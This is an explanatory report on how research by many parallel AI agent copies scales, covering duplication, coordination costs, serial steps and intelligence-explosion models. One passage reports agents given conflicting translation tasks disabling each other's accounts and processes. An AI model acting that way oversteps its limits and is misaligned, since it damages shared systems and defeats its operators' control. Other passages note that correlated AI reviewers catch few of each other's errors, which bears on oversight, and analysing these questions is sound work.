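| Ten agents with identical prompts and a shared log | 41.1 | 10 | 1.0745 |
| One agent | 61.9 | 14 | 1.0754 |

Ten agents with identical prompts produced less variety than one agent in the same number of trials. Giving the agents roles more than tripled the variety. But variety alone achieved little. Without the log, the agents with roles had almost as many different ideas but found only 3 improvements instead of 16. Each arrangement was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

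Zhong and colleagues also found that assigning topics had a large effect. In research on world models (AI systems that predict how an environment will change), Llama 4 Scout's diversity score rose from 35% to 61% when each copy received its own topic. Letting copies with topics read each other's proposals raised the score only to 63%, well below the human score of 84%. When every copy instead received the same overview of the area, including how crowded each direction was, Llama's score fell to 28%, perhaps because the copies all reacted to the overview in the same way.

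Asking for something unusual is less reliable. In *TIDE* (2026), agents looked for problems in software projects and digital workspaces. Those that worked in parallel and shared nothing found only a couple of distinct problems between them. Telling the later agents to look for less obvious problems helped in one setting and hurt in the other, and even where it helped, a single agent working alone still found more. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording the request for a metaphor cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% but did not clearly add distinct ideas.

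Copies can see in shared logs what the others have finished, but often not what they are about to do. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that worked on a software library and shared their notes. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second version of each feature added nothing to the best score. The first duplication happened before either agent could see the other's work. The second happened even though one agent had announced its plan, because the other had not reread the right note.

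Sharing experience and assigning roles together has given the most consistent gains. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of four agents tried to make short programs for graphics chips run faster. Compared with working independently, sharing experience alone helped in five of seven cases and hurt in two. Adding assigned roles produced the fastest program in all seven, with running times 2% to 27% shorter than independent agents achieved.

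A laboratory can also mix different models, but this has helped only a little so far. In Tang and Yang's data, ideas from different models were slightly less similar to each other than AI ideas in general, which closed about a third of the gap in similarity between AI ideas and human papers.

### When duplication is useful

One of the two agents that duplicated each other's work on the software library filed its result as an independent confirmation. Repeating work to confirm a result is worthwhile if the second attempt could have come out differently.

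Repeating an experiment protects against being misled by luck, and copies of the same model can do this well. A trained model's score varies a little with the random numbers used in training, so a change may look like an improvement by chance. In Gao and colleagues' full system, agents therefore reran changes that gave small improvements, using new random numbers, before accepting them. This takes extra experiments, but it stops the team from building on a false result.

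Copies are much less useful for catching errors in reasoning, because they are likely to make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent checking a group of models provides. Nine models from seven model families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is:

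k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The same calculation gave 5.8 for human annotators. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The formula never gives more than 1/φ votes, however large k is, and for these models that limit is about 2.6. If copies of a single model had errors correlated at 0.9, a million of them would be worth only 1.1 votes. The task is very different from research, so these numbers may not carry over, but any substantial correlation sets a limit of this kind.

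Weak checking also reduces the benefit of trying many approaches, because somebody has to recognise the best one. If a laboratory picks the attempt with the highest score, and scores have a correlation q with true quality, the expected gain from independent attempts is q times what a perfect judge would achieve. At q = 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 attempts is about as good as the best of 12 chosen by a perfect judge. For untested research ideas, q may be even lower. Si and colleagues tested whether AI evaluators could distinguish ideas that experts had rated highly from ideas they had rated poorly. The best evaluator was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement among the experts was also low, at 56.1%.

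Duplicated work that would be wasted in capabilities research could be a useful check in safety research, because capabilities results are usually easier to test. When an alignment technique has no decisive test, several separate attempts that reach the same conclusion may be the best evidence available. Nobody has measured whether this difference exists.

A greater need for replication would not by itself lower λ_S. If safety researchers spend half their effort on replication both before and after the copies arrive, the field is slower at every size, but a thousandfold increase in researchers still speeds it up by the same factor. λ_S could fall if the copies are not independent enough to check each other's work, because the laboratory would then have to rely on different models or on human researchers, whose number does not grow with the number of copies.

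## The cost of coordinating many research agents

Assigned roles and shared logs reduce duplicated work but add coordination overhead. Copies have to divide the work, keep each other informed, and check and merge the results. They also have to wait for shared resources, such as a computer or a file that another copy is editing. When two copies make incompatible changes, someone has to reconcile the versions.

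Waiting for a shared resource can by itself almost stop a team's work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

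Checking also gets harder as a project grows. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a task with 100 steps comes out right only 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of being right. The same holds for 100 merged pieces of work if any faulty piece spoils the result and the faults are independent. A large team therefore has to check each part more strictly than a small team does.

### Brooks's law and hierarchies

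The best-known account of coordination overhead is about human programmers. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and the manager has to divide the work again. There are also more people to keep informed. If every member of a team of n may need to talk to every other member, the number of communication channels is:

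n(n − 1) / 2

Ten people have 45 possible communication channels, one for each pair, while 100 people have 4,950 and 1,000 have 499,500. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) apply this count to AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. They note that the number of actual messages may be much lower, because the count includes every pair that could communicate.

In a hierarchy, agents communicate mainly with a lead. A lead with 999 helpers needs only 999 channels, but it has to handle all of them itself. If each helper sends a 500-token report, the lead must read about 500,000 tokens per round, which fills a million-token context after two rounds. Very large teams therefore need several layers. If each lead supervises ten agents, 1,000 workers need 111 leads in three layers, and a million workers need 111,111 leads in six. In both cases, only about a tenth of the agents are leads,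 so the overhead is modest.

Lost information may be the larger problem. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that agents have to compress their reasoning into short messages, and that the losses compound from layer to layer. If each layer passes on 90% of what the top agent needs to know, 73% gets through three layers and 53% gets through six. Agents in a hierarchy also have to wait for their lead. Wu and colleagues built a team of agents with a coordinator and specialised roles. It used about as many tokens as other multi-agent systems and produced web applications of similar quality, but it took longer.

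### Gunther's scalability law

Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, proposed a formula for how much a computer system gains from more processors or users. It can also describe a team of agents:

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

- C(N) is the output of N agents, as a multiple of what one agent produces.
- σ (sigma) is the cost of waiting for shared resources, such as a machine or a coordinator.
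- κ (kappa) is the cost of keeping every pair of agents consistent with each other. It multiplies N(N − 1), which is twice Brooks's number of channels.

If σ and κ are both zero, N agents produce N times as much as one. If only κ is zero, output levels off at 1/σ times that of one agent, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, which describes work that can only partly be divided among workers. If κ is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then falls, because each additional agent reduces the others' output by more than it adds.

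Suppose, purely for illustration, that σ is 0.02 and κ is 0.0001. Output then peaks at about 99 agents, who together produce 25 times as much as one. The table compares this with the same team without the κ term, and with the power law m^λ at λ = 0.7, the value in Davidson's model.

| Agents | Gunther's law | Gunther's law with κ = 0 | Power law, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
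| 99 | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| 300 | 19 | 43 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 48 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 50 | 631 |

Under the power law, output never falls as the laboratory adds agents, but under Gunther's law it eventually does, and 10,000 agents get no more done than one. Small experiments can easily miss this decline. If Gunther's law held, a laboratory that compared one agent with ten would measure 8.4 times the output, which corresponds to a λ of 0.92. Extrapolating with the power law, it would expect 1,000 agents to produce almost 600 times the output of one, but they would produce only 8 times as much.

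A laboratory could avoid this fall in output by leaving the extra agents switched off. It could also divide 990 agents into ten teams of 99 with separate projects, which would give about 250 times the output of one agent if the projects were independent. The fall in Gunther's law therefore applies to one closely connected team with a fixed way of working. The power law probably better describes a whole field that can reorganise itself as it grows.

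But reorganising requires suitable tools and methods, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. Better tools would lower σ and κ in Gunther's formula. For a single team to keep getting faster as it grows to a million copies, κ would have to be about one trillionth, a hundred million times smaller than in the example. This would require that almost no pair of copies ever needs to agree on anything.

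### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams let the agents talk to each other directly, and hybrid teams combined the two. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

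The results depended mostly on the task. Centralised teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better on web browsing. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on a planning game in which each step restricts the next ones. Teams whose agents worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because mistakes reached the final result unchecked. The factor was 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

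Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already got more than 45% right, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead remained. This should matter less for research problems at the edge of what the models can do.

Because the budgets were equal, the experiment tested whether to split a fixed amount of computation among several agents, whereas λ describes what happens when a laboratory adds agents and pays for their computation too. A team that does 39% worse than a single agent on the same budget might still outperform it when given ten times the budget.

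*More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) doubled a team from 10 to 20 agents and kept the time limit the same. With most models, the larger team completed more tasks in total, but the agents struggled to answer each other's requests in time. The study's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

Some experiments do find that performance rises and then falls as agents are added. One is *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where the number of tokens also grew with the square of team size, consistent with Brooks's count. The drop was largest in logic, where the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, fell by about 27% between one agent and eight. But these were exam questions, which one agent can answer alone, so the other agents mainly gave it more to read and more conflicting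 arguments to deal with.

Wu and colleagues measured token use rather than accuracy as teams of 1 to 32 agents built eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but that doesn't make eight the best team size, because tokens per agent don't measure how much the team gets done. The total tokens used on each application kept rising up to 32 agents.

The largest losses appear when each agent holds a different part of the information. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divided the input for a problem among several agents and compared their success rate with that of one agent that saw all of it. Teams of two succeeded 15% to 49% less often than the single agent. On the two harder levels, teams of 50 succeeded 80% to 100% less often. Agents in large teams also communicated with a smaller share of their teammates.

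However, models are getting better at coordinating. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only one of them knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in only 17% to 36%. Later models may therefore lose much less to coordination than measurements on models from 2024 or 2025 suggest, although a group of four is very small compared with a laboratory full of copies.

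Teams also need more computation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that creates other agents to search for information in parallel. Its figures, as cited in UT Austin's course slides *Parallel subagents*, show that the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. They also show that the team did 90.2% better than the single agent on Anthropic's own test of broad searches. The extra computation seems worthwhile for a broad search, which is among the easiest kinds of research to divide.

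### Software written by teams of agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. A C compiler translates C code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the system made the second one choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with the other agents' changes. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. After two weeks and almost $20,000 of computation, the agents had written about 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system.

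At first the work divided easily, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could take a different one. Later the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and this was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files. Different agents got different selections and found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. This is a good example of parallelization technology because the agents and the goal stayed the same and only the division of the work changed. But it depended on an existing,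 working compiler, and a research team usually has no correct answer to check each part of its work against.

According to the course slides, two tasks are independent if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. This rule is not always enough, because two agents may edit different files that both rely on the same assumption. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but some of the compiler's remaining faults were too hard for the agents to fix.

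Anthropic tried larger teams on a less well-defined project, giving 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code base. As the teams grew, a smaller share of their changes was merged into the game, especially with the older models. Teams of 80 agents submitted 876 changes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while also sharing much of the work. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

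Searching for security flaws is easier to divide among agents, because an agent that misses one flaw does not spoil another's work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could divide the work and review each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, the team of agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. Independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the team's flaws were outside those places, and within them the two methods found a similar number per token. Here the benefits of coordination seem at least to have made up for the tokens it used.

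### Why large teams did well in mathematics

Some of the largest agent teams of 2026 worked on mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to write a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages.

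The reports on translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem give the most detail about how such a team works. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated the known proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University.

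The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the statements to prove and their dependencies. Any agent could look up which statements were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents rarely had to edit the same file. The team proved about 29,500 theorems in 11 days.

Formal proofs suit large teams because agents can work on different parts independently. Once the team has agreed on the exact wording of a lemma (an intermediate result), one agent can prove it while another uses it in a later proof, without waiting for the first proof or reading it. Lean checks each proof automatically, and any valid proof will do. The agents have to agree only on the statements, so κ should be small.

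The statements themselves still need checking, because Lean can verify a proof but not whether an unproved statement is true or worth proving. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked a statement before work on it began, and caught several false ones early.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the project with 1,000 agents (one lead and 999 helpers). They replaced Prove2Me with an ordinary shared database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Earlier, when agents shared a single machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved the problem. The 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast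 as the first team.

That factor of nine does not give a value for λ, because the teams differed in more than size. The second team had a better model, a list of 60 statements that outlined the proof, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. Its finished proof was also only a seventh as long. The published figures suggest that the second team's agents were less busy. Together they wrote a third as many tokens in about a ninth of the time, which is about three times the first team's speed, with at least ten times as many agents. Some agents may have been waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their work, but differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

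OpenAI's and Axiom Math's successes show that large teams of agents can finish very hard projects, but without matching runs that used fewer agents, we can't tell how much of the speed came from the number of agents. Mathematics is also not typical of research. Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups already had human proofs, so the agents knew roughly how to divide the work. The Navier–Stokes problem had no such proof, so it is better evidence that a large team can help with discovery.

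### Which costs are lower for copies

Copies avoid much of the overhead that Brooks described. They start with the same general knowledge, so a thousand new copies need no training period and take no time from experienced colleagues. They use the same terms in the same way. A copy can also leave a complete record of what it tried, which another copy can read in seconds, whereas human researchers write down only a small part of what they know about a project.

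Agents still have to learn about the project itself. In the compiler project, each new session began with no knowledge of earlier work, and Carlini found that agents spent significant time orienting themselves. The agents kept detailed progress notes to reduce that time. Such notes get longer as a project grows, which leaves every copy that reads them less room in its context for its own task.

Copies with the same owner can work against each other if their instructions conflict, even though they have no careers to compete over. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to disable each other's accounts and processes. Newer models handled this better, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. A lab can avoid most of these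 conflicts by giving consistent instructions, though that becomes harder when thousands of agents write instructions for each other.

Training may also improve coordination between copies, as the gains of recent models in Anthropic's experiments suggest. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many agent teams depend on elaborate prompts and predicts that this will change.

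The need to review merged work will be harder to eliminate. *The Novelty Bottleneck* models teams of people who each direct AI agents, and finds that the best team size shrinks as the agents improve, because each person produces more work that the others have to keep up with. In this model, automatic tests and formal proofs remove most of the checking, but people still have to specify what they want.

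If checking a result takes a human reviewer 2% of the time an agent took to produce it, one reviewer can keep up with 50 agents, and a laboratory with a million copies would need 20,000 reviewers. AI reviewers would shorten the wait for review, but they may make the same mistakes as the copies they check. The need for review may slow alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment results are harder to test automatically.

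## Steps that must be done in sequence, and the ceiling they set

Even a team that never duplicated work and lost no time to coordination would have to wait for some results. Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with a new optimisation method. If the model learns faster than usual, the laboratory will tune the method next, and if it doesn't, the laboratory will look for a fault. Extra copies can't start the right experiment early, because the choice depends on the first result. The serial depth of a project is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

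SkyPilot's *Scaling autoresearch* describes an agent that edits a language model's training program, runs it for five minutes, checks the score and edits again. Even if the editing took no time, the agent could complete at most 288 rounds a day. With more chips it could test several edits in each round, but a chain of 288 edits that each build on the last result would still take a day.

### Amdahl's law

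Suppose a project takes one researcher 1,000 days. Fifty of those days go to steps that must come one after another, and any number of people can share the other 950 days of work. With N researchers, the sequential steps still take 50 days and the rest takes 950/N days. Writing σ for the sequential share, here 5%, the project speeds up by a factor of:

speedup = 1 / (σ + (1 − σ)/N)

This is Amdahl's law, and it gives the same curve as Gunther's law with κ = 0. The project takes at least 50 days however many researchers join, so the speedup never exceeds 1/σ, which is 20.

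| Researchers | Days for the project | Speedup | λ measured at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 145 | 6.9 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 59.5 | 16.8 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the percentage by which the project speeds up when the team grows by 1%. It equals the share of the project's time spent on divisible work. With ten researchers, that is 95 days out of 145, or 0.66. With 1,000 researchers, it is about one day out of 51, so adding more would barely shorten the project.

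As with Gunther's law, a λ fitted on small teams can be badly wrong for large ones. In this project, comparing one researcher with ten would give a λ of 0.84, which predicts that 1,000 researchers would be 328 times as fast as one. They would actually be only 19.6 times as fast.

The law somewhat overstates how long small teams take, because it assumes that nobody works on the divisible part during the sequential steps. If the two can overlap, ten researchers could finish in as little as 100 days instead of 145, but the limit is still 50 days.

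A more important objection is that Amdahl's law assumes a project of fixed size. *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) distinguishes this case from one in which the time is fixed and a larger team takes on a larger problem. In 1,000 days, 1,000 researchers could do about 950 times as much work as one researcher, because they could test many ideas in each round instead of one. But 950 times the work may produce far less than 950 times the progress. If the team keeps only the best idea from each round, testing 1,000 ideas instead of ten only about doubles how far the best one is above average, under the assumptions used earlier for independent attempts. Testing more ideas per round can raise progress above Amdahl's ceiling, but each additional idea adds less.

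A laboratory with spare chips could also run the next experiments before it knows which one it will need. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, it can run the first experiment, both possible follow-ups, the four that might come after those, and so on, all at the same time. Finishing ten steps in the time of one takes 1,023 experiments (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, 1,111 experiments cover only four steps. Researchers who can predict results need fewer experiments, because they can skip the unlikely branches.

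Trammell considers the extreme case, in which a laboratory tries every possible model at once and keeps the best. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion models to try. With present technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Work that only people can do sets a similar ceiling. Tadepalli derives a limit on research capacity for the case in which AI can do a share α of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and computing power is unlimited:

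limit = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − ε))

Here L is the amount of human labour, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well more work on one task can make up for less on another. When ε is close to 0, tasks can hardly substitute for each other, and automating 95% of them multiplies capacity by at most 20, as in Amdahl's law. At ε = 0.5 the limit is 400. This ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, but experiments that depend on earlier results must still be run in sequence, however capable the copies are.

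### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

Standard models of automated research assume that λ is the same at every team size, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In these models, at λ = 0.5, a robot factory could achieve a year's productivity improvement in ten minutes with about 2.8 billion times as many engineers. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, and probably repeat this several times before the factory produces more.

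Better tools could shorten the process. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes at once, and better robots could rebuild the line faster. So the limit is on how much research effort a laboratory can use productively at a given moment, and it rises as the tools improve. Trammell therefore proposes that effective research is the lesser of two quantities: the raw research inputs, and the amount that current parallelization technology can absorb. Writing P for the second quantity, the formula for research output becomes:

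dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · min(E, P)^λ

The standard formula holds until E reaches P, after which more copies add no speed. Suppose a laboratory goes from 1,000 researchers to a million, but its tools can support only 20,000. At λ = 0.5, its research becomes 4.5 times as fast, compared with 32 times under the standard formula.

In Trammell's account, P depends on two bottlenecks, the serial depth of experiments and the coordination of the copies. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, because copies avoid much of the overhead of human teams. Coordination might improve again if copies could one day exchange their full reasoning instead of short messages, but neither improvement would make a training run finish sooner.

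Trammell thinks that in the past, parallelization technology usually improved fast enough for the shortage of researchers to be the tighter limit. That could change if the number of copies grows much faster than any human workforce has. The effect on an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating itself, then depends on how fast P rises:

- If P rises at least as fast as research labour, the standard result holds and nothing slows down.
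- If P rises more slowly than research labour but still keeps ahead of the advancing frontier, an explosion happens, but more slowly.
- If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell describes these cases in words, but a simple version can be written as a formula. Suppose the number of copies is proportional to A and P is proportional to A^θ, with θ below 1. Once there are more copies than the laboratory can use, the growth rate is proportional to A^(θλ−β). It rises with A only if θ is above β/λ, which is 1/r. For growth to keep accelerating, each doubling of A would have to raise P by more than 64% if the returns ratio is 1.4, or by more than 88% if it is 1.1.

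An estimate of r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion. If the stock of chips is fixed, an estimate below 1 still rules one out, because a limit on useful copies can only slow research.

The argument's main weakness is that nobody has measured P or how fast it rises. If 100 million copies could already work productively with present tools, the limit would hardly matter for the first years of automated research. The formula also implies that the benefit of another copy vanishes at a particular team size, which is probably not true of real teams. A growing laboratory will first give out the tasks that are easiest to divide, so the benefit should shrink gradually, as in Amdahl's law.

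The copies themselves may also make P rise quickly. A laboratory with more copies than it can use has a strong reason to set some of them to work on better simulators and coordination tools. Trammell replies that this work is also research, with its own sequential steps and need for coordination.

Automation also has benefits beyond increasing the number of researchers. Trammell points out that AI researchers could become more capable much faster than people do, and that they presumably won't leave to start competing companies. So limits on parallel work could delay an intelligence explosion, but they may not.

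Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. If every group starts from the same point, the experiment can distinguish losses caused by parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating it with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

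Past improvements could also help show which steps must be done in sequence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small model to a fixed standard in the least time, and each record builds on the previous ones. Trammell's longer paper on the subject proposes studying this history to find out which improvements people could have discovered at the same time. METR (2026) has sorted the records by how deep each change was and where the idea came from. The seventh record came from upgrading a software library, which could probably have happened at any point. The eighteenth came from lowering one setting from 30 to 15, which may have helped only because of earlier changes. To find out, someone would have to test the lower setting without those changes.

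### Delays before new models join the research

In the simplest model of fully automated research, A becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. One unrealistic assumption in the model is that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method produces better AI researchers only after the laboratory has trained a new model with it.

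Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, added a fixed wait of length D to the model. The copies doing research at time t now depend on the level that the field had reached at the earlier time t − D:

dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t − D))^λ

The constant k converts the level of the field into research labour. Li and colleagues proved that with any fixed wait, however short, A stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. The proof measures progress by B = A^β, which turns the equation into:

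dB/dt = C · B(t − D)^r

Here C is another constant. If the wait is three months, progress on this scale during any three-month period depends only on what the field had achieved before the period began. That amount is finite, so B is still finite when the period ends. The same argument applies to each later period, and only a finite number of periods fit before any given date, so B is finite on that date.

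Growth is still extremely fast even with a wait. Li and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and an initial growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Without a wait, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month wait, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.37 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement would become a hundredfold one after about six months, 10,000-fold after another six, and 100-million-fold after six more.

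A λ of 1.40 means these figures include no parallelism penalty. However, the long-run doubling time of the logarithm is D · ln 2 / ln r, so the two exponents affect it only through their ratio. Halving both exponents would leave the doubling time at 6.37 months, although the field would take longer to reach that pace.

The result applies only if every improvement is subject to the wait. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't cover a system that also has instantaneous feedback. A more efficient way to run an existing model might come close to providing such feedback, because the laboratory could use it to run more copies almost immediately, without training a new model.

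Ord reaches a similar conclusion by treating progress as a series of rounds in which AI systems produce better ones. The length of a round is the generation time. For A to become infinite by a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before it, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so A does not become infinite by any date, however much each round improves it. But rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit into two years, so A becomes infinite within that time even if each round adds only a fixed amount.

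Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some forms of self-improvement, such as an agent rewriting the software through which it uses a model, take seconds, but they will probably stop producing gains if the model itself stays the same. Improving how a laboratory trains its models takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of making chips takes decades.

In the scenario Ord finds plausible, growth accelerates as AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes a very fast exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some upper limit. This is slower than in the model with a fixed wait, because Ord assumes that each round brings the same percentage improvement, while in that model, with r above 1, each round brings a larger percentage improvement than the last.

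A finite growth rate can still be unsafe. Ord points out that if automation only made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

More copies can make each round of research achieve more, but the thinking in a round takes less time only if the copies think faster. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that relies entirely on speed. In the model, AI researchers work on faster chips, and each doubling of chip speed also doubles the researchers' speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the later doublings finish within four years of the start. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of the problem and the time it takes to build a chip.

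Running copies faster takes chips that could also be used to run more copies. A laboratory with enough chips for 900 copies at human speed might instead run 30 copies at 30 times human speed, for the same total amount of thinking. In the formula from the first section, the rate of progress is proportional to s · N^λ, where s is the speed of each copy. The table gives this rate as a multiple of the rate of one researcher working at human speed.

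| Use of the same computing power | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 copies at human speed | 30 | 117 | 900 |
| 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 164 | 324 | 900 |
| 1 copy at 900 times human speed | 900 | 900 | 900 |

For a fixed total amount of thinking, running fewer copies at s times the speed multiplies progress by s^(1−λ). At λ = 0.5 and 30 times the speed, that factor is about 5.5. With no parallelism penalty (λ = 1), the factor is 1, so the laboratory gains nothing from running fewer, faster copies.

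Real laboratories can't trade copies for speed one for one, because chips usually produce the most text in total when they serve many copies at once. Running a few copies very fast wastes some of that capacity, but the waste is acceptable if the penalty for working in parallel is large. At λ = 0.5, a single copy at 30 times human speed makes as much progress as 900 copies at human speed, so the laboratory could lose up to 29/30 of its total output and still make the same progress. At λ = 0.7, it would need seven fast copies to match the 900, so it could lose only about three quarters.

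A severe parallelism penalty gives a laboratory a strong reason to run fewer, faster copies, which would recover part of the lost research speed. Forecasts that assume all available computing power is used to run copies at human speed will therefore overstate how much the penalty slows research.

### What faster thinking cannot shorten

The table assumes that everything the copies wait for speeds up along with them. To drop that assumption, divide a project's original time into a share w spent waiting for something other than thought, a share a spent on thinking that has to happen in order, and a share d spent on thinking that copies can divide. The speedup is then:

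speedup = 1 / (w + a/s + d/(s · N))

Suppose w is 5%, a is 20% and d is 75%. With 900 copies at human speed, the project goes 4 times as fast, because the sequential thinking still takes just as long. With 30 copies at 30 times human speed, it goes 17 times as fast. No combination of speed and number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the waiting still takes 5% of the original time.

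The ceiling is much lower where waiting takes up most of the time. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) estimates that if AI makes 40% of the work in science 90 times as fast, the whole becomes only about 1.65 times as fast. Duraisamy calls this analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes the shares stay the same. Scientists who think much faster might, for instance, plan their experiments so well that they need fewer of them.

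In AI research, the most important wait is for training runs to finish. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once. Up to a point, they also shorten each run, because the laboratory can use more data in each step and take fewer steps. Trammell argues that beyond that point, shortening a run takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

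A laboratory can avoid many long runs by experimenting on small models, as in the five-minute runs that SkyPilot describes. But some advances show their benefits only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives two examples, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (in which a model uses only some of its parts for each token). A laboratory that tested such ideas only on small models might discard them. To find them, it has to wait for large runs, and it can do only a few of those at a time.

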